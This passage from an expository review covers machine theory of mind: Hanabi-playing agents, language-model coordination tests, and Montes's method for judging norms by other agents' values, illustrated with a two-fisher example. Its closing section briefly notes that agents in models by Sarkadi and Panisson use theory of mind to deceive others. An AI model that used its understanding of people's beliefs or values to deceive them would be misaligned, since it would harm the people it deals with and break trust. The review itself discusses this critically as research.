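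The closest evidence comes from 2,040 games between people and three agents built by Eger and co-workers in 2017. Outer gives informative hints without considering what its partner will do. Intentional chooses hints according to the action it wants the human to take. Full does the same, and also interprets the human's hints as signals to play or discard. *The Convention Gap* reports that people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. Based on literal information alone, the plays were about equally risky with all three.

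Full is the most similar to a TomAbd agent because it tries to infer the intention behind a hint. Its own plays failed 15.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 32% implied by the literal information, so it gained useful information from its partners' choices but still made many mistakes. Intentional and Outer played almost only cards known to be safe, and their plays almost never failed. An agent that acts on its interpretation of human hints is therefore likely to make some damaging errors, and the Barcelona self-play games provide little evidence of how many a TomAbd agent would make.

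### Language models

Language models can state their interpretation of a hint in words, so their inferences can be assessed separately from their play. In the five-player test by Liang and colleagues, explaining a teammate's reasons well evidently didn't guarantee good play. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest game score, but it was only 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. Its explanations of why teammates had given hints scored 87 out of 100 for agreement with the teammates' stated reasons. Llama 4 Maverick's explanations scored 85, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 84, but its game score was 20 compared with GPT-4.1's 29.

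The Barcelona experiment has the advantage of turning the inference on and off, which shows that the inference changes the score, at least under that strategy. Liang and colleagues could only correlate the models' explanations with their results. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, also warn that language models' success on theory-of-mind tasks depends on how the task is formulated and doesn't establish robust social reasoning over longer interactions.

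Ramesh and colleagues obtained much higher scores from language models, partly by giving them more help. In one setting, the prompt listed what each card could be, given earlier hints, and included general strategy advice. Grok-3-mini then averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, close to the Barcelona agents' 17.97 and 16.50. The comparison is rough because Ramesh and colleagues played only ten games per team size and let teams keep their points after losing all their lives.

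When four of the models had to track the possible identities themselves, all four did worse. The average score fell by 1.2 points for o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the models' difficulty therefore lies in tracking what earlier hints ruled out, rather than in inferring why a teammate gave them. TomAbd agents don't have this problem because their logic programs store this information.

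Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed two language models, o4-mini and Grok-3-mini. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, even in teams of five. This is weak evidence that language models cope better than trained agents with unfamiliar partners, because only one pair of models was tested.

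*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gives reasons for doubt. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can let Bob see the animal, which loses the team 5 points, or signal with a lamp, which has no penalty. If the players haven't agreed on what the lamp means, the best plan is to show him the animal, which guarantees 5 points. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5, because many of them used the lamp and treated their own code as the natural one.

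When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it showed the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Newer models weren't consistently better, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. The researchers acknowledge that the game can't distinguish poor reasoning about a partner's beliefs from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

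A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently. But it made them too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played. Montes and colleagues avoided both problems by giving every agent the same strategy in advance.

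## From other agents' beliefs to other agents' values

Every player in Hanabi has the same goal, so an agent that infers its teammates' beliefs doesn't also have to infer what they want. Montes's doctoral research addressed the broader problem of building software agents that respect human values, which differ from person to person. In *Engineering Pro-social Values in Autonomous Agents*, Montes (2022) divided the project into a collective part, about rules for a whole group of agents, and an individual part, about how each agent reasons about others. The Hanabi model belonged to the individual part. She presented it as a way to build cooperation and empathy into agents, because an agent that takes a peer's perspective can understand the motives behind the peer's behaviour.

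The two parts shared an aim, but no mechanism connected them yet. In February 2023, Montes, Osman, Sierra and Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen published a position paper whose title Montes later reused for her thesis. They proposed that agents should use values to judge norms, meaning obligations, permissions and prohibitions that apply to a whole group. They left for later a "value-enriched theory of mind", which would let an agent reason about other agents' behaviour in terms of their values. In her thesis, Montes took up a narrower version, in which an agent estimates how another agent would judge a norm.

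### Values as goals

Montes took her account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He describes values as beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that hold across situations. People use them to judge actions and events, and consider some more important than others. The method in the thesis depends on his idea that each value expresses a goal, but not on his list of ten broad types of value, such as achievement, power and benevolence. The goal varies with the context. In the position paper's example, gender equality at work means equal pay and career advancement for equal work, while at home it means an even division of chores.

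To let an agent compute with a value, a programmer writes a function $f_v$ that scores any state of the world from −1 (strongly opposed to the value $v$) to 1 (strongly in favour). For equality of income, Montes uses the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large group has nearly all of it:

$$f_{equality} = 1 - 2 \times \text{Gini}$$

A Gini index of 0.2 gives a score of 0.6, and an index of 0.4 gives a score of 0.2. The formula measures only part of what people care about, since a village where everyone is equally destitute gets a perfect score.

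A norm is aligned with a value to the extent that its likely outcomes satisfy the goal representing that value. Suppose a tax has a 70% chance of producing a Gini index of 0.2 and a 30% chance of producing one of 0.4. If these outcomes score 0.6 and 0.2 for equality, the tax's alignment with equality is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Earlier researchers told their programs in advance which values each norm supports. Montes objects that this turns values into labels that an agent can't reason about. Her approach requires somebody to predict what a norm will do, which is often the hardest part of judging a policy.

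Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used this definition to search for good norms automatically. They treated norms as rules with adjustable settings, such as a minimum voting age, and looked for the settings with the highest alignment. They tested this on a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, summarises later work in which Montes, Osman, Sierra and two colleagues simulated policies that experts had classified as hostile to the poor. They found that these policies led to greater inequality than others. In both projects, the researchers judged norms from outside the group, as a policymaker would.

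### Why agents would need to know each other's values

Norms bind everyone in a group, but each agent has its own values. Montes therefore expects agents to bargain over norms and accept compromises that are not ideal for any of them. An agent that considers only its own values will keep making proposals that others reject. It would do better to judge each proposal by the other side's values before making it, which requires theory of mind.

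Montes cites simulations that give this argument some support. In these simulations, published in 2022 by de Weerd and co-workers, higher-order theory of mind helped agents negotiate, especially in unpredictable situations. But she goes too far in calling the ability essential for making proposals with any chance of being accepted. Bob could tell Alice what he wants, or she could learn it from the proposals he rejects.

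Neither alternative is fully reliable. Bob might exaggerate his demands to get a better deal, or he might not know his own priorities. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may be unaware of their value preferences until they have to act on them. An independent estimate would help Alice in both cases, although she could sometimes manage without one.

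The thesis contains no bargaining procedure. Montes notes that the norms agents settle on could favour some of them over others, depending on how the negotiation works and how much power each agent has. Osman describes later work with two other colleagues on automated negotiation in which agents consider social values such as fairness as well as their own gains.

### Judging a norm from another viewpoint

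Montes, Osman and Sierra also wrote a paper called *Perspective-Dependent Value Alignment of Norms* for a workshop in Kraków in September 2023. Osman's summary of it matches the method in the thesis. In *Values, Norms and AI*, his introduction to the workshop proceedings, Steels (2024) lists the paper among the frameworks for representing norms and values.

In the thesis, Montes defines the alignment of a set of norms $N$ with a value $v$, from viewpoint $P$, as

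$$\text{Algn}^{P}_{N,v} = \sum_{z \in Z} p(z)\, f_v^{P}(z)$$

where $Z$ is the set of possible outcomes, $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$, and $f_v^P(z)$ is its score from that viewpoint. To find out how Bob would judge a proposal, Alice goes through these steps:

1. She adds the proposed norms to the existing rules. The rules are in a logical language that Montes, Osman and Sierra designed for the purpose, in which each rule has a priority. A new norm can override an old one without anyone rewriting the rest.
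2. A program turns the rules into a game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. Alice then assigns each agent a payoff for each outcome.
3. She predicts how the agents will play by looking for an equilibrium that holds at every point in the game. This gives her the probability of each outcome.
4. For each outcome, she switches to Bob's viewpoint, as in Hanabi, and scores the outcome by what she thinks the value means to him. Then she restores her own beliefs.
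5. She multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results.

Switching from Alice's viewpoint to Bob's can change a score because she may think he has different beliefs or measures the value differently. Suppose three households have incomes of 10, 20 and 30. Alice's Gini formula gives an equality score of 0.56. If she thinks Bob doesn't know about the third household, the same formula gives 0.67 from his viewpoint. If she thinks he knows about all three but measures equality by comparing the lowest income with the highest, his score could be −0.33.

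Alice uses only half of the Hanabi model here. She switches viewpoint but doesn't use abduction, so she can't learn what equality means to Bob from anything he does. A programmer has to write down what Alice thinks it means to him.

Alice also doesn't switch viewpoints when she predicts behaviour in step 3. She uses her own estimate of everyone's payoffs, which Montes treats as financial, and values play no part in the agents' predicted choices. Alice could therefore predict that Bob will start a fight because it pays, and then give the outcome a lower score on his behalf because he dislikes fighting. Montes leaves the role of values in agents' decisions to future research. She notes that the program could easily use Bob's payoffs instead of Alice's, but that Alice would need much more information about him.

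The formula weights outcomes only by their probability, so a rare disaster has little effect on the total. Montes suggests that developers could give very bad outcomes extra weight where this matters.

### An example with two fishers

Montes illustrates the method with two fishers, also called Alice and Bob, who compete for two fishing spots, one better than the other. Under the default rules, they may fight over a spot. Under a first-to-arrive rule, whoever reaches a spot first may fish there. Under a first-to-announce rule, Alice announces a spot beforehand and has the right to it if she goes there.

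Alice judges these rules by five values. She measures equality with the Gini formula and achievement by her catch as a share of the largest possible catch. Power means winning fights and races, benevolence means having neither, and conformity means going to the spot one has announced. She assumes Bob interprets power, benevolence and conformity as she does. But she thinks he measures equality by the ratio of the smaller catch to the larger, and achievement by how far his catch exceeds hers. She also assumes that when they fish in different places, he overlooks any travel costs she has had.

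Each cell in the table gives Alice's own score, followed by her estimate of Bob's.

| Value | Default | First to arrive | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
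| Sum | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

The announcement rule has the highest total for both fishers, so Alice would propose it. Montes also argues, correctly, that it is Pareto optimal for Alice, meaning that no other rule would improve her score on one value without lowering it on another. But the default rules are also Pareto optimal for her, because they give her a higher score for power. The recommendation therefore depends on the totals, which weight all five values equally.

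Bob's result depends on that assumption. If achievement counts twice as much for him as each of the other values, his totals become −0.48 for the default rules, −0.54 for the race and −0.74 for the announcement rule. Alice's proposal drops from first place to last. Montes says the equal weights are only an example and leaves open how to combine values. In the position paper, she and her co-authors had suggested giving each goal a threshold that reflects its importance, but the fishing example doesn't use thresholds.

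The two fishers' formulas also exaggerate their disagreement about equality. The scores for the announcement rule imply that Alice's catch is worth 10 and Bob's is worth 5. Bob's formula gives this outcome a score of 0, while Alice's gives 0.67. (The table has 0.84, so the program may have calculated it differently.) Both formulas give an equal split the maximum score of 1, but their minimums differ. Alice's score uses the Gini index, which can't exceed 0.5 with two people and no negative incomes, so her score can't fall below 0. Bob's can fall to −1. Part of the gap therefore comes from the choice of scale rather than from how much either of them cares about equality.

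In an earlier version of the example, chance determined who could announce a spot. Montes gave the role permanently to Alice, which explains why Bob does so badly on achievement. A real person in Bob's position might well propose drawing lots or taking turns, but the list of options includes neither.

The example also can't show whether Alice understands Bob's values. Montes writes $g_v^{\beta}$ for the goal that agent $\beta$ uses to interpret a value $v$, and $g_v^{\alpha,\beta}$ for agent $\alpha$'s estimate of that goal. She acknowledges that $\alpha$'s predictions are only as good as this estimate. But the example specifies only Alice's estimate of Bob's values, not his actual values, so the estimate can't be checked.

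### Inferring values from behaviour

The Hanabi experiments don't fill this gap. Their agents inferred only facts about cards, and they could do so because they already knew their teammates' goal and strategy. When agents vote on norms, they may not know each other's beliefs or values. Bob might vote against the announcement rule because he cares a lot about catching more than Alice, or because he expects her to lie about where she is going.

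A developer could try extending the Hanabi agents to assume facts about values as well as cards. The search might then return both explanations of Bob's vote, but the basic model can't determine which is more likely. Montes and her co-authors suggest a different extension, in which agents would explain another agent's goals and intentions as well as its actions. To do this, an agent would first have to learn the other agent's goal, for example by overhearing a conversation or using a separate method for recognising goals.

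De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, would use probabilities instead. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A Bayesian model of his mind uses what is already known about his beliefs and tastes to calculate how probable each explanation is. If Ben is known to hate anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely.

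Even a perfect reading of behaviour would leave most values unknown, because people never get the chance to act on them. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to show it. He calls this the value generalization problem and proposes to solve it by inferring values from other values. People often value one thing because they expect it to bring about another. In simplified form, the value of an outcome $o$ is

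$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake, and $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't value the vaccination for its own sake, it is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. An AI that knew how she felt about the flu could predict that she would want the vaccination without ever seeing her get one.

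This approach could help Alice predict Bob's reaction to a rule that nobody has tried, which she would often need to do in a negotiation. She would still have to know what Bob expects the rule to do. De Font-Reaulx proposes the idea but reports no experiments. He also leaves open what an AI should do when someone's wishes rest on a false belief, for example that smoking is harmless. Bob will accept or reject a norm based on what he actually believes, so Alice would have to predict his mistakes as well.

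Other researchers have looked for evidence besides actions. *What Do You Care About* (2023) proposes a way for agents to infer another agent's values from her emotional expressions, but leaves inferring which values she puts first to future work. Alice would need to know this about Bob in the fishing example. Osman describes a study with a Barcelona hospital in which doctors mark whether a treatment promotes or harms each of four values, such as patient autonomy. A program then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. These formulas could replace a programmer's guess about what a value means, although the method relies on people answering questions rather than on an agent observing them. In 2026, Ajmeri and colleagues still found no framework that represents norms together with the values people express or reveal through their behaviour.

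### Understanding others and cooperating with them

An agent that understands what others value may use that knowledge against them. Agents already use theory of mind to deceive in the model by Sarkadi and colleagues and in the 2018 model by Panisson and colleagues that it extends. Montes says that theory of mind doesn't guarantee that agents will compromise or behave more socially, and that most research on modelling others concerns competitive settings. This is more cautious than her 2022 description of the Hanabi agents as a route to empathy. Those agents cooperate because they all get the same score and follow a strategy designed for a team.

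Steels makes a similar distinction between being aware of a norm and following it. A driver can know that a red light means stop and still drive through because the road is empty. In the same way, Alice can represent Bob's values accurately but give them no weight in her own decisions.

The fishing example doesn't show whether Alice cares only about her own values or wants the best result for whichever of the two does worse. In the first case, she proposes the announcement rule because it scores highest for her and Bob seems likely to accept it. In the second, she proposes the same rule because it is the only one with a positive total for Bob. To tell these motives apart, Montes would need a case in which the best rule for Alice, among those Bob would accept, differs from the one that is fairest to him.
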